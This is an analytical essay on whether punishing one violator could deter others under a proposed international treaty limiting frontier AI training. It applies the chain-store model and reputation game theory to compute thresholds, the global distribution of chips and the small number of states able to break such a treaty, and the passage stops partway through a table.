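# Limits of reputation-based deterrence when few states can violate an AI agreement

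## The agreement, its possible violators and the idea of making an example

Reputation-based deterrence is the attempt to prevent future offences by punishing a present one where others can see it. Governments are often advised to punish the first state that breaks a treaty, even if doing so badly hurts their own interests, because the punishment will persuade every state that is watching to comply. The formal case for this advice comes from the chain-store model in economics, in which one defender meets a long line of similar challengers. By contrast, only a few states could break an international agreement to limit frontier AI (the most capable AI systems of the day), one breach might permanently decide the outcome, and those states range from superpowers to countries that a superpower could coerce fairly easily.

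### What an agreement would limit

Nobody has negotiated such an agreement, so its likely contents have to be inferred from proposals. The most detailed is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which sets out a full treaty text with commentary on the articles. Four staff members of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival, wrote it. They want to keep anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, until researchers know how to build it safely. They think this may take decades.

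Nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so Scher and colleagues use a proxy, the number of calculations in its training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). States would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, and any further training of an existing model above 10²³. A developer planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to report it beforehand, open its code and data to review, and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. The ceiling is low enough to rule out runs that companies had already completed by 2025. The proposal cites estimates that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴.

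Checking compliance would rely mostly on tracking hardware, because frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Coalition states would locate existing chips, follow new ones from the factory, and keep every cluster larger than 16 Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent (about $500,000 worth in 2025) inside monitored facilities. They would also restrict research into better training methods, because the computation needed for a given level of capability falls about threefold each year, by the estimate Scher and colleagues use, and a fixed ceiling on computation would soon do little to limit capabilities.

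These measures are meant to catch secret cheating. Scher and colleagues point out that the measures do not stop a state that breaks the rules openly, and the proposal depends on export controls and penalties for that case.

The penalties escalate in stages. A state with a complaint notifies the accused, which has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain itself. If that doesn't resolve the complaint, it goes to an Executive Council whose initial members are the United States and China. The council can demand extra monitoring, require the violator to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions", which include sabotage by cyber operations, the seizure of chips, and military strikes on AI hardware. Except in emergencies, Protective Actions come last, after trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. The other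 parties promise not to treat a measured strike as a provocation.

The council acts by consensus, so on a plain reading the United States or China could block any finding against itself. But a single state with credible evidence may also take Protective Actions on its own judgement and face the council's review afterwards. In practice the enforcer (a state or coalition that has threatened to punish breaches) would be the United States and its allies if China violated the agreement, and China if the United States did. The two could act together against any other violator.

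Under the draft agreement, Protective Actions must be necessary and proportionate to preventing superintelligence, and they must end once the threat has gone. These terms don't let a state hit one violator harder than the case requires in order to deter the others. The draft sets no such explicit limit on sanctions. Scher and colleagues do, however, count on other governments drawing a lesson. In their commentary, they call the deterrence regime "core to the effectiveness of the agreement", and they want force available as a last resort so that the regime also deters governments that wrongly expect to benefit from a recklessly built superintelligence. Those governments matter here because one that already expected superintelligence to kill its own citizens would need no threat.

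### The position in December 2026

Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for their agreement did not exist. Governments now talk about AI far more, but as of early December 2026 none has accepted an international limit on training that is backed by penalties.

The United States and China have come closest to an official process. In late September they set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and agreed on a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match closely except that the American one uses President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that Scott Bessent listed the dialogue's aims before the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November. None of them is a limit on AI: they are preventing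 misunderstandings, sharing good practice in testing advanced models, keeping human judgement in control, and alerting each other to serious incidents.

After the meeting, Bessent said that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that involve AI. No written statement from the talks mentions this understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. On 20 November, Trump also announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but he did not say what they would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The two leaders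 had seemed further apart the day before the announcement, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

Wider efforts are weaker still. In September a White House official said Washington would press G20 countries not to create new AI oversight bodies (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*). Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes to conclude a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at the G20 summit in November 2027. Its four proposed safeguards are human control, transparency about risks and incidents, independent assessment of companies, and public benefit (IBTimes UK, *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*). The plan would need American and Chinese consent, and few people know what form it will take, according to Politico reporting relayed in enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των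 Προθύμων» για το AI*. On 4 December King Charles III launched the Dumfries House Principles, which the AI industry helped to write. They ask developers to bear a share of responsibility for foreseeable harms, but their backers did not design them to shape regulation (The National, 2026, *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology*).

No state has ever punished another for breaking an agreement to limit AI training, because no such agreement has existed. In the first case, any reputation an enforcer had for punishing violators would have to come from its conduct in other matters, such as trade disputes or nuclear proliferation.

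### Deterrence, credibility and making an example

Deterring a state means persuading it that a breach would leave it worse off than compliance. This depends on how much the punishment would hurt and how likely the state thinks it is. If the harm from punishment would be four times the gain from the breach, a state that thinks punishment is more than 25 per cent likely should comply. If the harm would be less than the gain, even certain punishment would not deter it.

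A threat is credible when its target believes that the threatener will carry it out, not just that it could. Punishment comes after the offence, often too late to prevent any of the harm. If punishing also hurts the punisher, the target may reason that a sensible government will protest but not punish.

Suppose a landlord tells her tenants that she will sue anyone who withholds rent, and one of them holds back £200. Suing him would recover the £200 but cost her £600 in fees and lost working days, leaving her £400 worse off than if she let it go. The tenant can work this out too, and he concludes that she is bluffing. If he is her only tenant and she expects no others, he is probably right. But if she has forty tenants in one building and they talk, suing the first shows the others that she is willing to sue. She comes out ahead once three tenants who would each have held back £200 decide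 to pay instead. The other tenants therefore have good reason to believe her threat, even though she would lose money on the first case alone.

Her lawsuit is exemplary enforcement, which means punishing a breach at a greater loss than the case itself justifies, in order to deter others. The £200 is her direct stake, or what she gains from winning this case, leaving aside its effect on everyone else. The same comparison applies to treaties, though the amounts are much harder to estimate. A government that cuts off trade with a violator loses exports and perhaps a partner it needed elsewhere. If stopping this breach is worth less to it than those losses, enforcement is worthwhile only if deterring breaches by other states makes up the difference. But enforcement can involve large losses without being exemplary. A government that believed a foreign AI project might end in catastrophe could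 have every reason to stop it even if no other state would know.

### Two reputations

The landlord has a reputation for punishing, while her tenants have reputations for paying what they owe. People discussing treaties can easily confuse these two kinds of reputation.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) deals mainly with how and when an agreement on training computation should end, but it also considers the violator's reputation. Finke supposes that the NATO countries and China have signed. In the more favourable of two settings, the signatories hold the keys to each other's AI infrastructure and can halt a violator's work by withholding them. In the other, no signatory can halt another's development. Finke adopts the second setting throughout, as a cautious assumption rather than a finding, and infers that the great powers would then face only minor material pressures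 and would comply mainly to avoid the reputational cost of a violation. Finke adds that reputation is worth most if states with advanced AI continue to gain from trade with states that lack it, which is uncertain. A government that expected superintelligence to free it from needing trading partners would have little reason to protect its reputation.

A state that cheats damages its reputation for keeping its word, whether or not anyone punishes it, while a state that lets another's breach pass damages its reputation for punishing, even if it has honoured all its own commitments. The United States and China would have both reputations at stake, because they are the most likely enforcers and the most capable possible violators.

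Finke's setting also limits what a reputation for punishing could achieve between great powers. Such a reputation makes punishment seem more likely but not more severe. If the available penalties are small compared with the gain from a breach, even a rival that is certain to impose them will deter nobody. Making an example can therefore deter a great power only if the penalties would seriously hurt it and it believes they are coming.

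### Few violators, decisive breaches, unequal power

Suing was worthwhile for the landlord because she had many tenants, her tenants were much alike, and she could afford to lose £200 now and then. An AI agreement may meet none of these conditions.

Few states seem to have the means to break the agreement. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if both countries stopped, the next closest actor would probably need a couple of years. Finke, using 2026 data, puts China about seven months behind the United States. Making an example of a violator burdens the enforcer, and only the later breaches it prevents can make up for that. With few possible violators, there are few such breaches to prevent, unless each state would have many occasions to cheat.

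A breach could also be decisive, because it might give the violator an advantage, or cause a disaster, that no later punishment could undo. Scher and colleagues take this view of superintelligence, writing that its creation "cannot be allowed to happen even once". They also acknowledge the worry that, because their draft agreement lets AI chips continue to exist, a country that decided to violate it might build superintelligence quickly and leave others little time to step in. A landlord who lets one month's rent go can still make an example of the next defaulter, but an enforcer that failed to stop a decisive breach might not get another chance.

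Possible violators also differ in power. The same escalating penalties would apply to a small state with a hidden data centre and to China or the United States, but enforcing them against a superpower would be more dangerous. A superpower could probably strike AI hardware in a weak country without great loss, though this would be a grave act. Striking hardware in the other superpower would risk a war between nuclear-armed states. Leaders in Beijing who watched the United States bomb a data centre in a small country might reasonably doubt that this was any evidence of how Washington would treat China.

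## How a reputation for punishing deters: the chain-store model

Reinhard Selten's *The Chain Store Paradox* (1974) poses a problem much like the landlord's. A chain store has a branch in each of twenty towns. In each town, one local firm must decide whether to open a rival shop or invest elsewhere. The firms decide one after another, and everyone learns of each decision immediately. When a rival opens, the store can share the market or start a price war that hurts them both. In the version given in *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited* (Trockel 1986), the store earns 5 in a town it has to itself, 2 in a town it shares and nothing in a price war.

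Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, restated the payoffs in a form that is easier to calculate with:

| What happens in a town | Entrant gets | Store gets |
|---|---|---|
| Entrant stays out | 0 | a |
| Entrant enters, store tolerates it | b | 0 |
| Entrant enters, store fights | b − 1 | −1 |

Here a is greater than 1 and b lies between 0 and 1. Payoffs are measured in units of the loss that a price war causes either side, compared with sharing the market. So b, the temptation, is the gain from unpunished entry as a share of the loss from punishment. An entrant that expects a fight with probability q gets b − q on average if it enters and 0 if it stays out, so it enters when q is below b.

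The number a is the store's gain when one entrant stays away, divided by the cost of one fight. The landlord's a would be only a half, since he gains £200 and a fight costs £400. Kreps and Wilson mostly study stores with a above 1, for which deterring one entrant gains more than a fight costs. They add that when a is below 1, the early rounds look the same if there are enough entrants.

### Why the threat looks empty

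A store with only one town is like a landlord with only one tenant. It would lose 1 in a price war and nothing by sharing the market, so it shares, and the rival, expecting this, enters.

Selten argues that the store never fights, even with twenty towns, where a fight in the first might seem to deter the other nineteen firms. He reasons backward from the last town. When the twentieth firm enters, there is no later entrant to deter, so the store shares the market, and the firm, knowing this, enters. In the nineteenth town, a fight could be profitable only if it kept the twentieth firm out, but that firm will enter whatever has happened before. So the store shares the nineteenth market too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, so all twenty firms enter.

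A record of past fights makes no difference to this argument. *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1981) points out that even if the store had somehow fought every entrant so far, the next entrant would still expect it not to fight, because that entrant is certain that the store loses by fighting.

Selten accepted the logic but doubted that people would follow it, and he called this mismatch a paradox. Trockel's figures show why the advice is hard to believe. A store that shares all twenty markets earns 40. A store that fights the first seven entrants earns nothing in those markets, but if this keeps out the next nine, it has already earned 45. Selten concluded that a theory of limited rationality was needed to explain how people choose strategies, and he sketched one in which people make decisions on three levels.

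Applied to a treaty, the argument implies that the enforcer's threat to make an example of a violator would not be credible, even at the start, if there were a last opportunity to cheat and every potential violator were sure that the enforcer would lose more by punishing a breach than by ignoring it.

Few treaties have a known last round. Milgrom and Roberts also consider an endless line of entrants who know the store's payoffs exactly. If the store cares enough about the future, there is an equilibrium (a set of strategies that no player gains by abandoning alone) in which it would fight any entry and every firm stays out. The threat holds because if the store tolerated one entry, every later firm would enter too. In another equilibrium, every firm enters and the store never fights, and there are infinitely many equilibria in between. Punishing one violator to deter others can therefore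 work under an open-ended agreement, but a government cannot tell from the theory which of these patterns its rivals expect.

### What a small doubt changes

Robert Rosenthal traced the paradox to the assumption that everyone knows everything about the game. He suggested that players should treat such games as ordinary decisions under uncertainty and assign their own probabilities to what the others will do. The weakness, as he recognised, is that the analyst can then choose any probabilities.

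Kreps and Wilson kept the game the same except that entrants are no longer certain of the store's payoffs. With probability δ (the initial belief), the store is tough, which means that it would rather fight than share even with nobody watching, because it gets 0 from fighting and −1 from sharing. Otherwise it is weak and has the payoffs in the table. The store knows which type it is, but the entrants don't, though they see every move. They might suspect that the store has lower costs than they thought, or that its owner enjoys a fight.

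Number the entrants backwards, so that n counts those still to decide, including the one now deciding. Let p be the entrants' current belief that the store is tough, which begins at δ. Kreps and Wilson show that play then follows these rules:

- An entrant stays out if p is above bⁿ and enters if p is below it. If the two are equal, it is indifferent, and it stays out with probability 1/a.
- A tough store fights every entry.
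- A weak store always gives in to the last entrant. Before that, it fights for certain if p is at least bⁿ⁻¹. If p is lower, it fights with probability (1 − bⁿ⁻¹)p ÷ [(1 − p)bⁿ⁻¹].

Since b is less than 1, bⁿ shrinks quickly as n grows, so a very small suspicion that the store is tough is enough to keep away the early entrants in a long line.

The entrants revise p according to what they see. When a firm stays out, nobody learns anything about the store, and p doesn't move. If the store tolerates an entry, it must be weak, because a tough store never does so. Then p falls to zero and stays there, and Selten's argument applies to every firm that remains. A fight also teaches the entrants nothing if a weak store would certainly have fought as well. It is informative only when a weak store might have given in. In that case Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light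 of evidence, gives

new p = p ÷ [p + (1 − p)f],

where f is the probability that a weak store fights. The bracket is the overall chance of a fight, from either kind of store. With the formula for f above, it comes to p ÷ bⁿ⁻¹, so the new p is exactly bⁿ⁻¹. The same expression explains the entrants' rule. They stay out when the chance of a fight, p ÷ bⁿ⁻¹, is greater than b, which is to say when p is greater than bⁿ.

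The new belief bⁿ⁻¹ also makes the next entrant indifferent between entering and staying out, so a weak store has to fight at odds that produce this belief. If it fought more often, a fight would be weaker evidence of toughness, the next firm would enter anyway, and the store would gain nothing from fighting. If it fought less often, a fight would be strong enough evidence to keep the next firm out for certain, and a weak store would then want to fight every time. At the odds in the formula, a weak store does equally well either way, because it loses 1 by fighting but has a 1/a chance of keeping out the next entrant, which is worth a.

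### Ten entrants

Suppose that ten firms are waiting, the temptation is 0.5, and the initial belief is 0.1.

| Entrants left | Belief needed to keep this one out | Actual belief | Chance that an entry would meet a fight | What the entrant does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 5 | 0.001 rising to 0.031 | 0.1 | 100% | Stays out |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 0.1 | 80% | Stays out |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.1 | 40% | Enters |
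| 2, if the store fought the last entry | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% | Indifferent |
| 1, if the store fought the last two entries | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | Indifferent |

The first seven firms stay out, although each thinks the store is nine times as likely to be weak as tough. The store doesn't have to fight any of them, so when the eighth firm decides, with three left, the firms have learned nothing about the store.

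The eighth firm enters because it faces a 40 per cent chance of a fight, below the 50 per cent that would deter it. The store has a 10 per cent chance of being tough, in which case it would fight, and a 90 per cent chance of being weak, in which case it would fight a third of the time. If the store gives in, the last two firms also enter and the store does not fight them. If it fights, p, the probability that the store is tough, rises to 0.25, and the ninth firm is indifferent between entering and staying out. If the ninth stays out, p remains at 0.25 and the tenth enters, because only a p above 0.5 would deter it.

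Over the ten rounds, a weak store can expect to earn 7a, compared with nothing in Selten's version. Entrants might come in only during the last three rounds, however many rounds there are, so with a hundred entrants the first 97 would stay out. Deterrence also doesn't require δ to be as high as 0.1. Kreps and Wilson note that if the entrants saw only a one-in-a-thousand chance that the store was tough, they would still stay out while more than ten rounds remained.

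The result is more sensitive to b, the temptation to enter. If b were 0.9, the first of ten firms would enter, because the belief needed to keep it out would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. An initial belief of 0.1 would deter a firm only if at least 22 were waiting. When the penalty only slightly exceeds the gain from breaking the rule, an entrant must be nearly certain of punishment to stay out, so a modest reputation isn't enough by itself.

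### Where the doubt comes from

These results depend on δ, which the theory doesn't determine. Kreps and Wilson suspect that an analyst could get almost any result from such a game by choosing the entrants' doubts cleverly enough, and they say that game theory can't help with the choice. Their equilibrium is also unique only under the mild assumption that a fight never makes the store look weaker.

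But very little doubt is enough to upset Selten's conclusion. Even if every entrant knew that the store was weak, the store could still deter them as long as each was unsure whether the others knew. Kreps and Wilson credit this point to Milgrom, and Milgrom and Roberts work through an example with two entrants. Selten's backward argument needs everyone to know the store's payoffs, to know that everyone else knows them, and so on without end. Governments never know this much about one another, so Selten's result that the threat is empty seems to rest on a less realistic assumption than the result that reputation deters.

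Milgrom and Roberts suggest several reasons why entrants might doubt that a store would give in. The store might be playing a larger game that extends beyond these towns, it might have many managers with different aims, or it might have committed in advance to fighting entrants. The last possibility is the most attractive to an enforcer because it suggests that a state could commit itself to punishing violations, for instance by passing a law that triggers sanctions automatically.

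Adolph and Wolfstetter (1996), in *Reputation and Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, tested that idea and found that deterrence failed. In their version of the game, there is a small probability that the store can commit itself to a plan for all the towns, and the entrants see the plan with a slight chance of error. Suppose the plan includes some fights. A weak store would copy the plan until the last town where it calls for a fight, in order to protect that town. The entrant there would therefore have learned nothing about which kind of store it faced, and its belief would still be at the starting level, too low to keep it out. A store that foresaw this would drop the fight from its plan. The same reasoning removes each earlier fight, so every firm enters and the store never fights.

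Their result depends on ruling out plans that leave some responses to chance, and they concede that other outcomes may be possible with such plans. Still, the result suggests that the doubt has to be about what the enforcer wants. If other governments suspected that an automatic-sanctions law had waivers, they would be in much the same position as these entrants.

### When a reputation is worth its price

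So far, all rounds have counted equally. Now suppose the store values each round at only ρ times the one before it, where ρ is less than 1. Fighting lowers its payoff by 1 now. The most it can gain in return is a in every later round forever, which is worth ρa + ρ²a + ρ³a and so on, or ρa ÷ (1 − ρ). This exceeds 1 only if ρ is greater than 1/(a + 1).

Kreps and Wilson find that if ρ is lower, a weak store yields at the first challenge, however many entrants are waiting. Each entrant then compares p with b, as if its town were the only one. If ρ is higher, entrants early in a long line still stay out, though some details of play near the end change.

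The discount applies per round, so the time between rounds matters as much as the enforcer's patience. If a = 1.5, the threshold is 0.4. An enforcer that discounts the future by 10 per cent a year has a ρ of 0.9 if opportunities to break the agreement come yearly. If they come once in ten years, ρ is about 0.35, and the same enforcer would give in at once. Many possible breaches over the next century therefore add little to deterrence if most of them are far away.

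Milgrom and Roberts, whose article appeared alongside Kreps and Wilson's, reach the same conclusion with a different model. Every ordinary store loses by fighting, some more than others, but entrants believe there is a small chance that the store follows a fixed rule of fighting everyone. Entrants also differ in how well they could use their money elsewhere. The main finding is that a reputation is worth more, and a store will accept larger losses to build it, when the store can use it more often, either because more markets remain or because less time passes between them. When stores have more to gain from a reputation, more of them are willing to fight, so fewer firms enter, which makes the reputation even more valuable.

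They also calculate how many fights a consistently aggressive store would face. Suppose every potential entrant could earn at least three-quarters as much by staying out as by entering unopposed. If entrants think there is about a one-in-a-thousand chance that the store always fights, at most four will enter, however many there are. The limit is nine at one in a million and fourteen at one in a billion. So a store with an effective reputation would rarely fight. This makes such reputations hard to study, because a long peace could mean either that the threat works or that nobody wanted to enter.

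In these models the entrants learn about the store only from how it treats other entrants, but real enforcers also reveal themselves in other ways. *Entry Deterrence with Public Signals* (Dilmé and Kolb, 2025) adds public news at the end of each round that gives slight evidence of whether the store is tough or weak. A weak store can still build a reputation by fighting, but the news tends to erode it. A longer line of entrants therefore gives the store more to protect, but also gives the entrants more time to discover that it is weak.

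Which effect is stronger depends on the cost of a fight. Dilmé and Kolb prove that if this cost is below a cut-off, even a tiny initial belief deters the early entrants when the line is long enough, as in the original model. If the cost is above the cut-off, entrants who start with a low enough belief will enter no matter how long the line is. The cut-off is higher when the store is more patient, when it gains more from each deterred entry, and when a fight hurts entrants more. It is lower when entrants gain more from an unopposed entry.

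The news matters most to a very patient store. Without it, a store that gained 1 from each deterred entry and discounted each round by 5 per cent would pay any cost below 19 for a reputation, and this limit would rise without bound as the store became more patient. With news, the limit stays finite even for a store that doesn't discount at all. If the news is revealing enough, the store faces roughly the single-town game again and its reputation is worthless.

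I doubt democracies in particular can take much comfort from this, because foreign governments learn something from their elections, budget debates and leaks about which losses a leader would accept.

 

Sanctions against a large trading partner are a hard case on both counts. They are expensive, and a government usually debates in public for months whether they are worth the expense, so the target learns much about the government's willingness to punish.

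### From price wars to sanctions

Kreps and Wilson list international diplomacy among the settings where their reasoning should apply, and *Reputation Pays* (Salonen and Wiberg 1987) gives military deterrence as an example. An early full application is *Reputation and Hegemonic Stability* (Alt, Calvert and Humes 1988), which uses a model of repeated play, incomplete information and reputation to restate the theory that one dominant state keeps international economic arrangements stable. In some versions of that theory the dominant state wins cooperation by providing benefits, and in others by coercion. Alt and colleagues argue that a single account based on reputation fits both, and they illustrate it with OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel. They also allow for states of different sizes, which the chain-store game does not.

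For an agreement limiting frontier AI, the terms translate as follows:

| Chain-store game | AI agreement |
|---|---|
| Store | Enforcer |
| Entrant | Possible violator |
| One entrant's decision | Opportunity to break the agreement |
| Entry | Breach, such as a training run above the legal limit |
| Sharing the market | Letting the breach pass |
| Price war | Sanctions, seizure of chips or other penalties |
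| b | Temptation |
| a | The enforcer's gain from one breach that never happens, relative to the cost of one punishment |
| δ | Initial belief that the enforcer is tough |

An enforcer is tough if its direct stake in stopping a breach is greater than what it would lose by punishing the breach, and weak if its stake is smaller.

The chain-store model applies to an AI agreement only if there are many opportunities to violate the agreement and those opportunities are alike. They needn't belong to different states. Kreps and Wilson show that one rival with N chances to enter behaves just like N rivals with one chance each, provided that only the store's payoffs are in doubt. The opportunities have to be alike because, in the game, a fight in one town is evidence about the next only because every entrant has the same temptation and a fight costs the store the same in every town. Milgrom and Roberts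 likewise expect a price war to deter only firms that regard their own markets as similar to the one where it happened.

The stakes in each round also have to be small. The store adds up its gains and losses across all the towns, and no single entry can ruin it or change the game in the remaining towns. A weak store has reason to fight early only because the later rounds are sure to come.

For a reputation to deter, others must also be able to see violations and how the enforcer responds. Each entrant in the game sees every earlier entry and the store's response, but breaches of an AI agreement might be secret, and so might some of the penalties. A cyber operation that quietly disabled an illegal data centre could stop the violator without adding to the enforcer's reputation, because no other state would know who had done it, or perhaps that anything had happened. Hesitation is also hard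 to interpret, since an enforcer that held back for lack of proof might look the same from outside as one that was no longer willing to punish.

The model assumes that the store's character never changes, but governments do change. After an election, other states might go back to something like their initial belief about the government's willingness to punish, whatever the previous administration did. If so, a punishment could deter later violations only until the leader who imposed it leaves office.

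Finally, the store only defends its own markets, and no entrant has to decide whether to punish it, whereas the United States and China would be both enforcers and possible violators. When Kreps and Wilson let a single repeat entrant also have a reputation to protect, the quiet deterrence of the ten-entrant example gives way to a war of attrition, in which each side keeps fighting in the hope that the other will give up first.

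## How many states could break the agreement, and how many times

In the ten-entrant example, the first seven firms stayed out because enough other firms had yet to choose. An agreement to limit frontier AI might have two or three states that could break it, or several dozen. The number depends on the kind of breach and on whether one counts states or the occasions on which they could break the agreement.

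### Where the chips are

American companies own most of the world's AI computing power. The world total has reached 17.1 million H100-equivalents, meaning it matches the combined speed of that many Nvidia H100 chips, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The research institute Epoch AI estimates that the United States accounts for 72 per cent of the computing power acquired since 2022, and 78 per cent of that acquired in the first half of 2026, as Yam News (2026) reported in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成*. China has about 10 per cent. It has a larger share of the chips, about 18 per cent, but many of them are slower models, partly because of export controls. On these figures, all other countries together have roughly 18 per cent of the computing power.

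Epoch AI was able to use customs records because almost all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging. These records may miss chips that middlemen later move to another country, but an earlier count by location gave a similar result. In May 2025, Epoch AI found that about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI chip clusters was in the United States and 15 per cent was in China. Germany, Japan and France, long strong in scientific supercomputing, had marginal shares.

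Ownership is even more concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent at the start of 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Most of the largest sites are American too. China had three of the sixty or so biggest AI data centres that were running or under construction in July 2026, according to *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026). But those sixty or so sites account for only about 27 per cent of the world's AI computing power, so much of it is at smaller sites.

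The United States and China account for nearly all the computation used for frontier models in the database behind *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard*. That database covers only notable models, so it provides little evidence of what other states could do if they tried.

Chip production depends on a few companies outside both countries. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) estimate that TSMC, in Taiwan, makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and that probably only two or three of its plants run the process used for most AI chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines those plants need. According to MIRI, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron dominate the market for the fast memory that AI chips require. China is trying to build every link of this chain at home, but MIRI expects slow progress.

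The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that China is about 6.5 months behind the United States, close to Finke's seven months and the six months that Scher and colleagues give. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports the institute's estimate secondhand on a financial news site, so it deserves less weight than the original would. The institute estimates that the American advantage in training computation, about sixteenfold, would by itself imply a lead of 13 months. Chinese companies make up roughly half of that lead through distillation, training their own models on the outputs of American ones.

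Scher and colleagues put the gap to the third-placed state at a couple of years, but this estimate is much rougher. Finke's work makes that gap less reassuring. If a state that was far behind bought the chips for a run at the agreed limit, it could put up the building in 4 to 12 months, judging by the fastest data centres so far. (Finke's assumed limit is about what one large American data centre contributes to a frontier run, far higher than 10²⁴ FLOP.) A lack of chips and skilled people therefore holds most states back more than construction time does.

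### The count depends on the rule

Breaking the main rule of the draft agreement would be cheap. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* estimates that a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would cost "around a million dollars" and envisages using about 1,000 chips. At the speeds that Scher and colleagues assume, 1,000 H100s would finish in about twelve days. Applying an 18 per cent share to the Stanford total gives the states outside America and China perhaps three million H100-equivalents, enough for some three thousand such clusters. Foreign companies own many of these chips, and a government might struggle to take them over, but a shortage of hardware would not stop a determined middle-sized state.

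The cost of reaching a compute limit rises in proportion to the limit. Clark (2024), in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, estimated that a run of 10²⁵ FLOP cost $10.4 million and one of 10²⁶ FLOP cost $104 million at March 2024 prices. Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, thought that very few companies had spent $100 million on a single run, but that many had spent more than $10 million, probably including France's Mistral.

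MIRI staff acknowledge that a lower limit is harder to police, since 1,000 chips working on a 10²⁴ run are much harder to notice than 100,000 chips working on a 10²⁶ run. They give this argument for a higher limit little weight because nobody knows how much computation would produce superintelligence, and they call even 10²⁴ a gamble.

The lower limit on further training of existing models, 10²³ FLOP, would be even easier to break. Sixteen H100s, which could stay unmonitored, would reach it in about 73 days, compared with two years for 10²⁴ FLOP. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models had already been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone can download the published weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of many of them.

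| Breach | What it takes | Who could probably do it |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining a published model beyond 10²³ FLOP | 16 H100s for about 73 days | Almost any state, and many companies |
| Training a new model beyond 10²⁴ FLOP | About 1,000 chips for 12 days, or $1 million | Dozens of states |
| Training a new model at 10²⁶ FLOP | About 100,000 chips for 12 days, or $100 million | The United States, China and perhaps a few others |
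| Selling the most advanced lithography machines to an outsider | Control over ASML | The Netherlands |

The last column is a judgement based on the costs. The bottom row is included because different states may be able to break different rules. The Netherlands, for example, is unlikely to build superintelligence, but it could do more than almost any other state to help someone else build it.

An enforcer would worry most about the breaches that the fewest states could commit. MIRI thinks today's frontier models, which took far more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train, are not yet dangerous in the relevant sense, so a million-dollar run in a middle-sized country would be a breach but probably not an emergency. For a breach that an enforcer would go to great lengths to prevent, the only challengers might be one rival superpower and, some years later, one more state.

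### One, two, three or four challenges

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the initial belief that the enforcer is tough is 0.1 and the temptation is 0.5, and that only a few challenges will ever be possible. The first possible violator faces at least a 10 per cent chance of punishment, because a tough enforcer is certain to punish. Any additional chance depends on how often a weak enforcer would punish to look tough.

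If only one challenge is possible, a weak enforcer lets the breach pass, and the chance of punishment stays at 10 per cent.

If two states could violate the agreement, a weak enforcer might punish the first to deter the second. The second will be deterred only if, after seeing the first punished, it thinks the enforcer is at least 50 per cent likely to be tough. So half of the enforcers that punish must be tough. Tough enforcers make up 10 per cent of the total, so another 10 per cent can be weak enforcers that punish, which is one in nine weak enforcers. The total chance of punishment is 20 per cent.

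With three possible challenges, a third could still follow the second, so the second violator hesitates if it believes there is a 25 per cent chance that the enforcer is tough. Tough enforcers then need to be only a quarter of those that punish the first violation. If 10 in every 100 enforcers are tough, 40 in every 100 punish, so the chance of punishment is 40 per cent. With four possible challenges, the belief required is 12.5 per cent, so the chance of punishment is 80 per cent.

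| Challenges possible in all | Belief in toughness that makes the next challenger hesitate | Weak enforcers that punish the first breach | Chance of punishment | First violator's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no next challenger | none | 10% | 0.4 |
| 2 | 50% | 1 in 9 | 20% | 0.3 |
| 3 | 25% | 1 in 3 | 40% | 0.1 |
| 4 | 12.5% | 7 in 9 | 80% | −0.3 |
| 5 | 6.25% | all | 100% | −0.5 |

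The last column is the temptation minus the chance of punishment, measured in units of the harm punishment does. A state expects to gain from a breach as long as that chance is below 50 per cent, so it takes four possible challenges to deter one. Deterrence sets in abruptly because each extra challenge doubles the chance of punishment.

When the temptation is 0.9, the chance of punishment must exceed 90 per cent to deter the first possible violator. That chance is 10 per cent with one challenge, and each extra challenge multiplies it by about 1.11 (1 ÷ 0.9). It is 14 per cent with four challenges, 26 per cent with ten, 82 per cent with 21 and 91 per cent with 22, so deterrence takes at least 22 challenges.

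The same calculation gives the number of challenges needed for other values:

| Temptation | Initial belief 0.3 | Initial belief 0.1 | Initial belief 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
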